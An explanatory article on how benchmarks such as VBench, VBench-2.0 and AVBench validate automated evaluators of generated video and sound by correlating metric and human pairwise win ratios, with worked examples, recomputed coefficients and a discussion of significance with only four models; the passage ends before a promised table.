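# Validating automated evaluators of generated content with human win ratios

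## How pairwise choices become a win ratio and a correlation

Generative models produce text, video, speech or motion from a prompt, and their developers need to tell which model does it better. People can judge the outputs, but human judgement is slow and costs money each time a new model appears. Many benchmarks therefore rely on a metric, an automated evaluator that scores or compares outputs. A metric can be anything from a short formula to a language model acting as judge.

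Developers often validate a metric by comparing it with human judgments. They show people two outputs that different models made from the same prompt and ask which is better. From the answers, they calculate a win ratio for each model, roughly the share of its comparisons that it won. They calculate a second win ratio for each model from the metric's scores, then correlate the two lists. They report a high correlation as evidence that the metric agrees with people. How strongly it supports the metric's reliability depends on details that can't be seen from the correlation alone, but most of them are visible in an example small enough to work by hand.

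### Why people compare rather than score

Automated metrics sometimes fail badly. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), the video benchmark that set the pattern for this kind of study, argued that the usual metrics for generated video were inconsistent with human judgement. *AVBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video with sound, tested some general-purpose evaluators on deliberately difficult mismatches, such as a soundtrack shifted by a fraction of a second or a description with one to three words changed. CLAP, a model that matches sounds to text, got 48.9% of the audio-text cases right, and ImageBind got 49.9% on audio and video, which is about as good as guessing. Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, got only 25% because it tended to answer "yes, these match" whatever it received. Any of these models would still return an answer for every clip,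 and a user couldn't detect the problem from the answer alone.

Developers need human judgements to check against. Asking raters "which of these two is better?" avoids a problem with asking for scores out of ten, which is that people do not share a scale. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) point out in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that even trained raters use a scale differently from one another, and that one rater may use it differently on another day. Their example is LIVE, a well-known collection of image quality ratings. Its makers ran seven sessions, each limited to a single type of distortion, and then needed eight further experiments to align the seven scales.

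*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon's crowdwork platform, with 100 people in each. Each person either gave a number for every item or picked the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could compare the two groups' error rates. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, its error rate was 17%, against 46% for the converted scores. Direct comparison was also faster. Counting spelling mistakes took a median of 525 seconds, while picking the paragraph with more of them took 144.

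The gains were modest on the tasks most like judging a generated video. Two of the seven tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, had no right answer, so "error" there meant disagreement among the participants. Comparing items instead of scoring them reduced that disagreement from 31% to 29% for taglines and from 27% to 22% for relevance. Each comparison also provides only one bit of information, while a score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is the better choice only when its noise is low enough to make up for the lost information.

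Other researchers are less convinced that comparisons are better than ratings. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that even a clear comparison between the two worst items does little to identify the best ones. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, tried both methods and found no strong evidence for preferring either. It also notes that an output can be better than its rival and still not be good, a caveat that applies to everything computed from comparisons.

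### Forced choice, with a way out

The question "which of these two?" comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), an observer might see a dim light in the top or bottom half of a screen and have to answer "top" or "bottom", guessing if they cannot tell.

Yang and colleagues describe their human study as 2AFC (two-alternative forced choice), but their four experts could also declare a tie, so the choice was not strictly forced. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, call the version with a third answer the ternary format. Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, used it widely.

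Researchers disagree about whether to offer the third answer, "no preference". García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana favour it. They argue that undecided observers do not guess evenly, since some lean towards whichever item came first and others towards the second, and that these guesses cannot be separated from real judgements afterwards. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against it. They simulated observers who chose "no preference" whenever two items were close in quality, and they counted each such answer as half a vote for each item. The estimates became more stable, but the estimated differences between items were too small.

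The two positions are closer than they sound. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana fit a statistical model that includes indecision explicitly, while the simulation splits undecided votes evenly. The win ratio also splits them evenly, so the simulation's warning applies to it. Giving each model half a point matches the average result if every undecided judge tossed a fair coin. If the judges would have guessed right more often than that, because they half-noticed a real difference, the split pulls both models' win ratios towards one half.

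### The win ratio

Let W, T and L be the numbers of comparisons that a model won, tied and lost. Its win ratio is

(W + 0.5T) / (W + T + L).

A model that loses every comparison gets 0, one that breaks even gets 0.5, and one that wins every comparison gets 1. Huang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use this formula. Many papers call the result a win rate, but that term can also refer to a slightly different measure. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of language models that play judges questioning a lawyer, reports a "strict" win rate, which counts only outright wins, and a weighted one, which gives credit for ties. Over 152 matches per model, the two produced nearly the same ranking. Matches in which annotators preferred opposite models also counted as ties, so a tie in this study does not always mean that anyone judged the two outputs equal.

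In medicine, "win ratio" means a different quantity. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011), in *The win ratio*, proposed comparing patients on a new treatment with patients in a control group, pair by pair, and dividing the number of winners by the number of losers, ignoring ties. That ratio runs from zero to infinity, with 1 as the break-even point. Clinical statistics also uses the benchmark formula, under names that include "win proportion" and "win probability" (Scheidegger, Wandel and Mütze, 2026, *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds*). The "win odds" is that proportion divided by one minus itself.

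With many ties, the two formulas give very different impressions of the same data. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* re-analysed the heart trial IAMI, in which 88% of the patient pairs tied. The clinical win ratio was 1.40, which looks like a solid benefit, but the win odds were 1.04. Both figures fit a split of about 7% wins and 5% losses, for which the benchmark formula would give a win ratio of 0.51. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, prefer to keep the ratio of wins to losses and report the difference between the two percentages beside it. Benchmark papers usually do neither, so a win ratio near 0.5 can mean that a model won about as often as it lost, or that the judges could hardly tell the models apart.

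The metric usually scores one output at a time, so applying the same formula to it requires turning its scores into pairwise results. *CineRecon* (2026), a benchmark for models that reconstruct film scenes, gives the clearest version of the rule. For each pair of outputs that humans compared, the rule compares the metric's scores on the same dimension, meaning one aspect of quality judged on its own. The output with the higher score gets 1 and the other gets 0, or each gets 0.5 if the scores are equal. The human and metric win ratios then cover the same comparisons.

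Two scores tie only if they are exactly equal, which is rare for some metrics and common for others. The evaluators that Yang and colleagues trained return probabilities, which almost never match exactly, so one output nearly always wins, even where people saw no difference. A metric that only marks outputs right or wrong ties often, as happens with two dimensions of MBench, the motion benchmark in *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* (2025). One remedy for too few ties is to choose a threshold and call a tie whenever two scores differ by no more than that, as *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) does for scores of long research reports.

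Either way, the conversion discards the margin. A score of 0.801 against 0.800 earns the same point as 0.9 against 0.1. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk object more generally that vote counts usually put items in the right order but do not correctly capture how far apart they are.

### Three correlation coefficients

Each model now has two numbers, a human win ratio h and a metric win ratio m, and is one dot on a chart of m against h. The model-level correlation measures how closely the dots follow a common trend. Papers use three coefficients for it, all of which run from −1 to 1.

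Pearson's coefficient measures how close the dots lie to a straight line. For every model, take the distance of h from the average human win ratio and the distance of m from the average metric win ratio, and multiply the two. Add up the products and rescale:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²],

where h̄ and m̄ are the averages. Models far from the average weigh most, because their distances are large and the formula multiplies them. A value of 1 means that the dots lie exactly on a rising line. It does not mean that the two win ratios are equal.

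Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. Replace the best human win ratio by 1, the next by 2 and so on, do the same for the metric, and correlate the ranks. If no two models share a rank, the formula reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of models. A pair is concordant if people and the metric put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With no equal win ratios,

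τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Kendall's τ is the easiest of the three to interpret. A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the right order and 20% are in the wrong order.

Papers differ in which correlation coefficient they report. Huang and colleagues report Spearman, Yang and colleagues report Pearson, and *CineRecon* reports both. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks written arguments rather than models, reports Spearman, Pearson and Kendall. A metric with a Kendall correlation of 0.7 in one paper may be as good as a metric with a Pearson correlation of 0.9 in another.

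### Four models, sixty comparisons

Suppose a study compares each of the six possible pairs of four models, A, B, C and D, ten times. People may declare ties, but the metric's scores are so finely graded that they never tie.

| Pair | People: win / tie / loss for the first model | Metric: win / loss for the first model |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 5 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 7 |
| A–C | 6 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 |
| A–D | 8 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 1 |
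| B–C | 4 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 4 |
| B–D | 7 / 2 / 1 | 8 / 2 |
| C–D | 6 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 |

In the human judgments, model A has 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 wins, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 ties and 5 losses, so its win ratio is (19 + 3)/30 = 0.733. The clinical formula would give 19/5 = 3.8. Under the metric, A has 3 + 7 + 9 = 19 wins and 11 losses, so its win ratio is 19/30 = 0.633. The other models' ratios are calculated the same way.

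| Model | Human win ratio | Metric win ratio | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.733 | 0.633 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.583 | 0.700 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.467 | 0.467 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.217 | 0.200 | 4 | 4 |

Both columns average 0.5. The products of each model's two deviations from 0.5 add up to 0.134, and dividing by the scaling term, 0.146, gives a Pearson coefficient of about 0.92. For Spearman, two models are each off by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For Kendall, five of the six pairs of models are in the right order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

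The metric ranks the wrong model first despite a Pearson correlation of 0.92, which a paper could report as strong agreement. People preferred A to B by five to two, with three ties, but the metric put B ahead by seven to three. Anyone who used it to pick the best of the four models would therefore pick B. This mistake barely affects the correlation because D, which is far below the rest on both lists, supplies 63% of the sum in the numerator. The metric can identify a clearly bad model, which is useful, but leaderboards exist mostly to separate the good ones.

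The win ratios also don't show instance-level agreement, which is how often the metric and people gave the same verdict on a single comparison. The totals in the table give only a range for it. If the metric's wins fell on the same prompts as the human wins wherever possible, the metric and people would agree on 44 of the 60 comparisons, or 73%. If the wins fell on different prompts wherever possible, they would agree on 18, or 30%. Both cases produce the same win ratios, and so the same three coefficients.

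### Ratios relative to the pool

Both columns must average 0.5 because each comparison is worth one point, which either goes to the winner or is split equally between the two models. With n models and k comparisons per pair, there are kn(n − 1)/2 points in total, and each model takes part in k(n − 1) comparisons. The average win ratio is therefore one half, whatever the judges choose. If all four models improved by the same amount, their win ratios would not change.

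The argument needs a balanced design, in which every pair of models meets equally often. Suppose A meets only B, C meets only B, and B loses every time. A and C score 1, B scores 0, and the average is 0.67. Worse, A and C look equally good, although we know only that both can beat B. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects that averaged win rates ignore the strength of the opponents and need every model to play every other. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, therefore ranks chatbots with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength s and sets the chance that chatbot i beats chatbot j at e^(sᵢ)/(e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)), so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more.

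A balanced design makes the ratios fair within the model pool, the set of models that the study compares, but the ratios still depend on which models are in the pool. Removing D from the example changes the human win ratios for A, B and C to 0.675, 0.475 and 0.35, and the metric's to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.35. Pearson's coefficient drops from 0.92 to 0.38, Spearman's from 0.8 to 0.5 and Kendall's from 0.67 to 0.33, even though neither the metric nor any comparison among A, B and C has changed. A developer can therefore get a high correlation by including a model that everybody agrees is bad, and may well do so unintentionally.

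Adding a model can even change who comes first. Suppose a fifth model, E, joins the human comparisons, and B beats it nine times out of ten while A beats it only three times out of ten, with no ties. A's win ratio falls to 0.625 and B's rises to 0.663, so B now leads, although people still prefer A to B in direct comparisons. Voting theorists know this effect from the Borda count, a rule that awards points by position on each ballot and under which a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat the datasets in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates, and note that, without ties, ranking by average win rate gives the same order as the Borda count.

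The effect of the choice of opponents is clearest when there is only one. To save money, some chat model benchmarks compare every model with a single fixed opponent, the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 chat models as the anchor in turn, with the same 750 prompts and the same language model as judge, and compared each resulting ranking with the human one from Chatbot Arena. Kendall's coefficient was 0.58 with Qwen3 32B as the anchor and 0.32 with o3, the strongest model of the set. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models compared with each other.

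## VBench: the video benchmark that set the pattern

Huang and colleagues released VBench in November 2023 and presented it the following year at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Two successors repeated the whole procedure. The VBench paper includes enough numbers to recompute its results, and the recomputed results differ from the published description in important ways.

Developers at the time often summed up a video model in a single number, such as the Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much a set of generated videos differs statistically from a set of real ones. Huang and colleagues objected that one number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, and that users have different priorities, with some minding flicker most and others mainly wanting the video to follow the prompt. VBench therefore splits quality into 16 dimensions. Seven concern the video itself, such as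 whether its motion is smooth, and nine concern its match to the prompt, such as whether a chair that should be pink is pink. Each dimension has its own metric and a set of around 100 prompts, though some dimensions share a set.

Most of the metrics reuse an existing vision model. Subject consistency measures whether a subject, such as a cow, looks the same throughout the clip. The DINO model turns each frame into a list of features, and the metric compares every frame with the first frame and the one just before it, then averages the similarities. For motion smoothness, the metric deletes every other frame, has an interpolation model fill the gaps, and measures how far the filled-in frames differ from the deleted ones, since smooth motion is easier to fill in accurately. For colour, the GRiT model finds and captions the object, and the metric counts how often the caption gives the requested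 colour, leaving out frames where the object is missing or the caption mentions no colour.

A completely still video would get a perfect score for subject consistency. VBench therefore has a separate dimension, dynamic degree, for whether anything moves.

### The human study

The study compared four text-to-video models of that period: LaVie, ModelScope, VideoCrafter and CogVideo. Huang and colleagues kept the number of prompts down because generation was slow. LaVie took 90 seconds to make a clip a few seconds long, and CogVideo took more than two minutes.

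Each of the four models made five videos for every prompt. VBench sorted these into five groups, each with one video per model. The four videos in a group form six pairs, so N prompts give N × 5 × 6 comparisons for a dimension. With 100 prompts that is 3,000 comparisons, and every model takes part in the same number of them, 1,500.

Annotators saw two videos in random order, with the prompt and a question about one dimension, such as "Is the style of the video in the Van Gogh style?" They chose "A is better", "B is better" or "Same quality". They had to judge only that dimension, so they should prefer a flickering video in the right style to a steady one in the wrong style.

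To make the labels reliable, Huang and colleagues wrote an instruction document for each dimension, with examples of what counted as better and what counted as the same. Annotators first labelled 60 trial pairs, and the researchers went through every wrong answer with them. The real labels came in packages of 60. Annotators rechecked a random 20% of each package, and a package with more than 10% errors went to a different person for relabelling. The researchers then ran the same check themselves. If any package failed, they threw out all the labels for that dimension and started again from the instructions.

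These strict controls probably removed a lot of carelessness. The human win ratios therefore record how trained people applied the researchers' definition of each dimension, and an annotator who honestly saw things differently would have counted as a source of error. The ratios are a reasonable way to test whether a metric measures what its designers meant by "subject consistency", but they are weaker evidence of what ordinary viewers would prefer.

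### The sixteen coefficients

For each dimension, Huang and colleagues plotted the four human win ratios against the four metric win ratios and reported a coefficient that they labelled Spearman's. The table lists all 16 reported coefficients in order, with the range of the human win ratios and the Spearman coefficient calculated from the win ratios in their supplement.

| Dimension | Published coefficient | Spearman, recomputed | Human win ratios, lowest to highest |
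|---|---|---|---|
| Motion smoothness | 0.9980 | 1.0 | 0.14–0.66 |
| Appearance style | 0.9965 | 1.0 | 0.40–0.58 |
| Multiple objects | 0.9898 | 1.0 | 0.30–0.62 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.9865 | 1.0 | 0.21–0.83 |
| Spatial relationship | 0.9759 | 1.0 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Temporal style | 0.9753 | 0.63 | 0.35–0.58 |
| Subject consistency | 0.9651 | 0.8 | 0.20–0.70 |
| Background consistency | 0.9412 | 0.8 | 0.27–0.65 |
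| Scene | 0.9407 | 0.8 | 0.26–0.78 |
| Overall consistency | 0.9327 | 1.0 | 0.14–0.77 |
| Imaging quality | 0.9216 | 1.0 | 0.14–0.79 |
| Human action | 0.8915 | 0.8 | 0.41–0.58 |
| Temporal flickering | 0.8873 | 1.0 | 0.06–0.88 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.8209 | 1.0 | 0.31–0.62 |
| Object class | 0.8037 | 0.8 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Colour | 0.6073 | 0.8 | 0.48–0.51 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that "VBench evaluations across all dimensions closely match human perceptions". This is a fair description of the coefficients for most dimensions, but it overstates the match for colour.

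The colour result may be weak evidence for or against the metric. The four models' win ratios span less than four percentage points, whether computed from human judgements or from the metric. Either the models were about equally good at colours or annotators often could not tell them apart. In both cases the metric had little difference to detect, and chance could decide the models' order.

### Why the figures cannot be Spearman coefficients

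Spearman's coefficient uses only ranks, and four models can be ranked in only so many ways. With n = 4 and no ties, the formula becomes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/60 = 1 − Σd²/10.

The rank differences d add up to zero, so an even number of them are odd, and the sum of their squares is even. The coefficient can therefore only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on down to −1, and none of the 16 published figures is one of these values.

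Ties allow a few more values of Spearman's coefficient for four models, but none strictly between about 0.949 and 1, where seven of the published figures lie. The highest value below 1 occurs when one list ties the two middle models and the other list agrees in every other respect. The ranks are then 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 4, and Pearson's formula applied to them gives 4.5/√(4.5 × 5), or about 0.949.

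Here are the win ratios for subject consistency, with the mean score that VBench publishes for each model.

| Model | Human win ratio | Metric win ratio | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 0.700 | 0.679 | 91.41% |
| ModelScope | 0.563 | 0.491 | 89.87% |
| CogVideo | 0.533 | 0.583 | 92.19% |
| VideoCrafter | 0.204 | 0.247 | 86.24% |

For Pearson's coefficient, the products of the deviations from 0.5 add up to 0.1126 and the scaling term is 0.1167. Their ratio is 0.965, the published figure. For Spearman's, ModelScope and CogVideo swap places between the two rankings, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. Pearson's formula reproduces the published figures for all 16 dimensions, apart from differences in the third or fourth decimal that come from rounding in the win ratios.

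Huang and colleagues made a similar slip, or at least used the same symbol, in a side experiment on flicker. Their flicker metric works on static scenes, so they tested whether people would rank the models differently on videos with more movement. They collected human win ratios for flicker on three sets of videos, from static to lively, and found correlations of 0.9861, 0.9912 and 0.9960 between the sets. They write these as ρ, the usual symbol for Spearman's coefficient, but that coefficient cannot take any of these values with only four models. As Pearson correlations, the figures still support the conclusion that movement hardly changes the human results for flicker.

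The mislabelling changes VBench's overall average little. The published coefficients average 0.91, and the true Spearman coefficients average 0.90. People and the metric rank the four models in exactly the same order in nine dimensions, including temporal flickering and dynamic degree, whose published coefficients are among the lowest. The correct formula would have given slightly higher figures in those dimensions.

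The Spearman label can mislead badly in individual dimensions, though. For temporal style, which covers things like zooms and slow motion, people ranked ModelScope first and LaVie second, while the metric ranked LaVie first and tied ModelScope with VideoCrafter. The reported coefficient of 0.9753 is a Pearson coefficient, and it is high mainly because CogVideo came last on both lists. A reader who sees it labeled as Spearman will assume that the metric ranked the models almost exactly as people did.

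CogVideo also lost far more heavily in that dimension under the metric than among people. It won about one comparison in a thousand by the metric's scores, but people gave it a win ratio of 0.35. The metric, a video-and-text model called ViCLIP, gave CogVideo a mean score of 7.8%, against more than 25% for each of the others. ViCLIP produced a similar gap in overall consistency. To include image generators in that dimension, Huang and colleagues replaced ViCLIP with CLIP, an older model that matches still images to text. CogVideo then scored 27.8% and the other three between 30.8% and 33.0%, so much of the gap seems to come from ViCLIP rather than from the videos. Neither Pearson's coefficient nor Spearman's reveals this, because a model that people rank last fits the trend whether the metric puts it last by a small margin or a large one.

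### Win ratios in the study, mean scores on the leaderboard

A second mismatch matters more to people who use the benchmark. The human study tests metric win ratios, but VBench scores each video separately and publishes each model's mean score instead of ranking models by win ratio.

Win ratios and mean scores can rank models differently. Suppose model X scores 0.90 on four prompts and 0.40 on a fifth, while model Y scores 0.85 on all five. X wins four of the five comparisons, so its metric win ratio is 0.8 and Y's is 0.2. But X's mean score is 0.80 and Y's is 0.85, so ranking by mean puts Y first. Either ranking can be sensible, since someone who needs to avoid occasional very poor results should prefer Y. But a study that validates the ranking by win ratio has not validated the ranking by mean score, or vice versa.

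This happened in VBench itself. For subject consistency, CogVideo has the highest mean score of the four models, but LaVie has the highest win ratio under both the metric and human judgment, and people rank CogVideo third. Correlating the human win ratios with the mean scores instead of the metric win ratios lowers Pearson's coefficient from 0.97 to 0.88 and Spearman's from 0.8 to 0.4.

The order also changes in motion smoothness, the dimension with the best published coefficient. The metric win ratios rank LaVie first, as people do, but the mean scores rank CogVideo first, by 96.47% to 96.38%. In temporal flickering, CogVideo's mean is slightly higher than VideoCrafter's, 97.64% against 97.60%, although people gave VideoCrafter a win ratio of 0.44 and CogVideo only 0.06. The fourth change is in spatial relationship, where LaVie and ModelScope swap places. In temporal style, ModelScope and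 VideoCrafter tie on metric win ratio, but VideoCrafter has the higher mean, although people ranked ModelScope above it. The two orders are the same in the other 11 dimensions.

The size of a difference between scores is as hard to interpret as its direction. VideoCrafter's mean score for motion smoothness is 91.79%, less than five points behind the leader, but it won only 10% of its comparisons under the metric and 14% among people. Four points on this scale can separate a model that nearly always loses from one that wins more than half the time. On dynamic degree, ModelScope and VideoCrafter are 23 points apart, but their human win ratios differ by only eight points.

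Publishing mean scores is useful because, unlike a win ratio, a model's mean score stays the same when someone adds a new model. Mean scores also let developers test their own model without first obtaining the videos of all the others. However, the study does not also correlate the mean scores with the human win ratios. Doing so would take only a few lines of code, since the human data are the same.

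### VBench++ and a longer leaderboard

In *VBench++* (2024), Huang and colleagues added three dimensions to the benchmark for models that animate a still image: whether the subject stays true to the image, whether the background does, and whether the camera moves as the prompt specifies. They scored seven of these models. They also scored six text-to-video models on a new set of dimensions they call trustworthiness, which covers fairness across cultures, gender bias, skin tone bias and safety.

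Judging bias requires looking at several videos together. If a model makes ten portraits of a nurse, and seven show one gender and three the other, it scores 0.6 on the gender metric. Annotators therefore compared groups of ten videos from the same prompt and chose the group that was fairer or safer. The rest of the calculation was unchanged, and Huang and colleagues again report good agreement with people in all the new dimensions. For the original dimensions, they reprinted the four-model results with the Spearman label.

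By the time of *VBench++*, the leaderboard had added 32 models to the original four. Its page, which the project publishes under the name Vchitect, lists human alignment among the benchmark's strengths. Most of the newer models are much better than those in the human study. Huang and colleagues give scores for eleven of them, and nine have a higher mean for motion smoothness than any of the original four. The top four, Gen-2, Pika, Kling and Gen-3, score between 99.23% and 99.58%.

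The coefficient of 0.9980 for that dimension comes from four models that scored between 91.79% and 96.47%. It shows that the metric separates VideoCrafter's jerky motion from the smoother motion of the other three. The original study can't establish whether people notice a difference of a third of a percentage point near the top of the scale, because it included no models that scored that high. The metric may well still work in that range, but someone would have to compare those models to find out.

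### VBench-2.0

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *VBench-2.0* because good models were getting close to the top of several VBench scales. Its 18 new dimensions cover harder problems. Some concern failures such as a hamburger that stays whole after a person bites into it, or a walker whose legs move without carrying him anywhere. Others test whether bodies have the right number of limbs, whether materials behave as physics predicts, and whether a video can follow a story of 150 words or more.

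Many of the new metrics use a vision-language model, which takes in video and text, to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hamburger is visibly smaller after a bite. For complicated scenes, the vision-language model describes the video and a second language model checks the description against the prompt.

The human study followed the old design, with five videos per model for each prompt and six pairs per group, but used about 70 prompts per dimension instead of 100. It again compared four models: HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX-1.5, Sora at its low 480p resolution, and Kling 1.6. The 18 annotators spent 284 hours, including training and corrections. With roughly 2,100 comparisons in most dimensions, that comes to about half a minute per comparison of two videos that last five to ten seconds. This workload helps explain why the number of models stayed at four. With so few models, the evaluator's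 scores could easily agree with human win ratios by chance, however many comparisons there are.

VBench has far less human data for diversity than for its other dimensions. Annotators compared two sets of 20 videos, each set made by one model from a single prompt, and there were only ten prompts. Each model's win ratio for diversity therefore comes from 30 comparisons, against about a thousand for other dimensions. VBench reports the diversity coefficient, 0.9453, in the same table as the others without marking this difference.

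In the nine dimensions on human figures, creativity and physics, the published coefficients range from 0.8170 for composition, the ability to combine things that do not occur together in reality, to 0.9946 for human identity, which measures whether a person keeps the same face. Zheng and colleagues, too, wrongly label their coefficients Spearman's. The actual Spearman coefficients are 1.0 in three dimensions, 0.8 in five and 0.4 in one.

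The 0.4 is for human anatomy, where the published figure is 0.9546. The metric gave HunyuanVideo the highest win ratio, 0.68, ahead of Sora and Kling. People put Sora first with 0.70, Kling second with 0.66 and HunyuanVideo third with 0.59. CogVideoX-1.5 was far behind on both lists, with 0.13 from the metric and 0.05 from people. This agreement alone is enough to produce a coefficient above 0.95, even though the metric ranked the wrong model first among the three good ones.

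The problem with the mean scores in the first VBench is worse here. For human identity, which has the best coefficient of the nine dimensions, people preferred Kling, then HunyuanVideo, then Sora, then CogVideoX-1.5. The metric win ratios give the same order, except that they swap HunyuanVideo and Sora. But the published mean scores put Sora first with 78.57%, HunyuanVideo second with 75.67% and Kling third with 71.95%. The Spearman coefficient between those means and the human win ratios is only 0.2. Someone who wanted a model that keeps faces stable would see the mean scores and a reported agreement with people of more than 99%, and pick Sora, which people ranked third.

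## AVBench: what a correlation over four models can show

VBench and VBench-2.0 each asked people to compare four models. AVBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, applies the same procedure to generated video with sound, and its human study also has four models. It correctly labels its correlation coefficients as Pearson's, and several are above 0.95. But a coefficient that high is weaker evidence than it looks when it is calculated from only four points.

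### Ten dimensions, three trained evaluators

AVBench focuses on clips of people, mostly people talking. It has 350 normal prompts, with one or two speakers in a quiet setting, and 120 hard ones, with features such as several speakers, interruptions and background noise.

Three of AVBench's ten dimensions measure consistency between sound and text, between picture and text, and between sound and picture. For each, Yang and colleagues trained an existing multimodal language model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a pair matches. To make the training data, they had a language model describe 30,000 real clips, then created mismatched versions, for example by changing the pitch of the sound or replacing "woman" with "boy" in the description. This gave them 100,000 matching and mismatching pairs per dimension. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes"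 and "no", so it also reflects the evaluator's confidence.

The other seven dimensions use existing tools. For example, SyncNet compares lip movements with speech, and Whisper transcribes the speech so that AVBench can check the words. DF-Arena, a detector of synthetic voices, measures speech realism, and NISQA predicts how listeners would rate the audio quality.

Yang and colleagues scored five models: Sora 2, Veo 3 Fast, Wan 2.6, Kling 2.6 and Seedance 1.5 Pro. The human study covered only the first four, with four experts judging one dimension at a time. The paper reports six of the ten correlation coefficients in its text and the other four, for audio-video consistency, audio aesthetics, video quality and video aesthetics, only in a chart.

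| Dimension | Pearson's r | Two-sided p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech content | 0.9779 | 0.022 | 0.28 to 0.9996 |
| Speech realism | 0.9668 | 0.033 | 0.08 to 0.999 |
| Video-text consistency | 0.9653 | 0.035 | 0.06 to 0.999 |
| Audio-text consistency | 0.9488 | 0.051 | −0.14 to 0.999 |
| Lip synchronisation | 0.8194 | 0.18 | −0.67 to 0.996 |
| Audio quality | 0.8012 | 0.20 | −0.70 to 0.996 |

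The coefficients are from the paper, and the p-values and intervals follow from the standard formulas below. Yang and colleagues conclude that AVBench is "a robust and reliable evaluation framework". The last two columns are hard to reconcile with this conclusion, at least for the correlations.

### How often chance gives a high coefficient

The p-value is the chance of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if the metric's scores and people's judgments were unrelated. For four points, the calculation goes back to an experiment that used measurements of criminals' fingers.

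In *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, Student (1908) drew 750 samples of four men from a table of the heights and left middle finger lengths of 3,000 criminals. He paired the heights from each sample with the finger lengths from the next, so that there was no true correlation, and calculated r each time. The values were spread about evenly between −1 and 1.

Student guessed a general formula from this. For n unrelated, normally distributed points, the relative frequency of each value of r is proportional to

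(1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2).

Ronald Fisher later proved that the guess was right. With n = 4 the exponent is zero, so every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and the two-sided p-value is 1 − |r|. For audio-text consistency it is 1 − 0.9488, or 0.051, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. For audio quality, one out of five studies of a useless metric would produce a coefficient at least as far from zero.

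The same rule applies to VBench, since the 16 figures Huang and colleagues published are actually Pearson coefficients. Seven of them are above 0.95 and so pass the 5% test. If all 16 metrics were useless, we would expect about one to pass, so VBench as a whole did much better than chance. But calling individual dimensions validated requires correcting for having run 16 tests. The simplest correction divides 5% by 16, and only motion smoothness, at 0.9980, still passes. For AVBench, dividing by ten raises the threshold to 0.995, and none of the six coefficients in its text reaches that.

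*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) had the same problem when it correlated metrics with human scores across text generation systems. The best correlation, 0.73, was significant, but the others, between 0.49 and 0.59, were not.

Student's result assumes normally distributed data, and win ratios can be far from normal. The worst case is when one model is an outlier in both the metric scores and the human win ratios. If the metric's outlier were random, it would match the human one a quarter of the time, and the coefficient would then be high regardless of how the metric ordered the other three models. VBench's temporal style dimension is close to this case, because CogVideo's metric score is far below the rest. The formula gives a p-value of 0.025 for this dimension, but 0.25 is a fairer estimate.

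Ranks avoid the normality assumption but carry less information. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a metric that ordered them at random would have a 1 in 24 (4.2%) chance of matching the human order. Even perfect agreement can't give a four-model study a smaller p-value than that from ranks alone.

### What the interval adds

A p-value only measures the evidence against no correlation at all. A confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. The usual method, due to Fisher, stretches the scale with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts back:

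tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

With four models the square root is 1, so the margin is the full 1.96. For audio-text consistency, artanh 0.9488 is 1.82, so the interval runs from −0.14 to 3.78 on the stretched scale. This converts back to correlations from −0.14 to 0.999, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly perfect.

The next table shows how quickly this improves with more models. The last column assumes that the coefficient stays at 0.9488.

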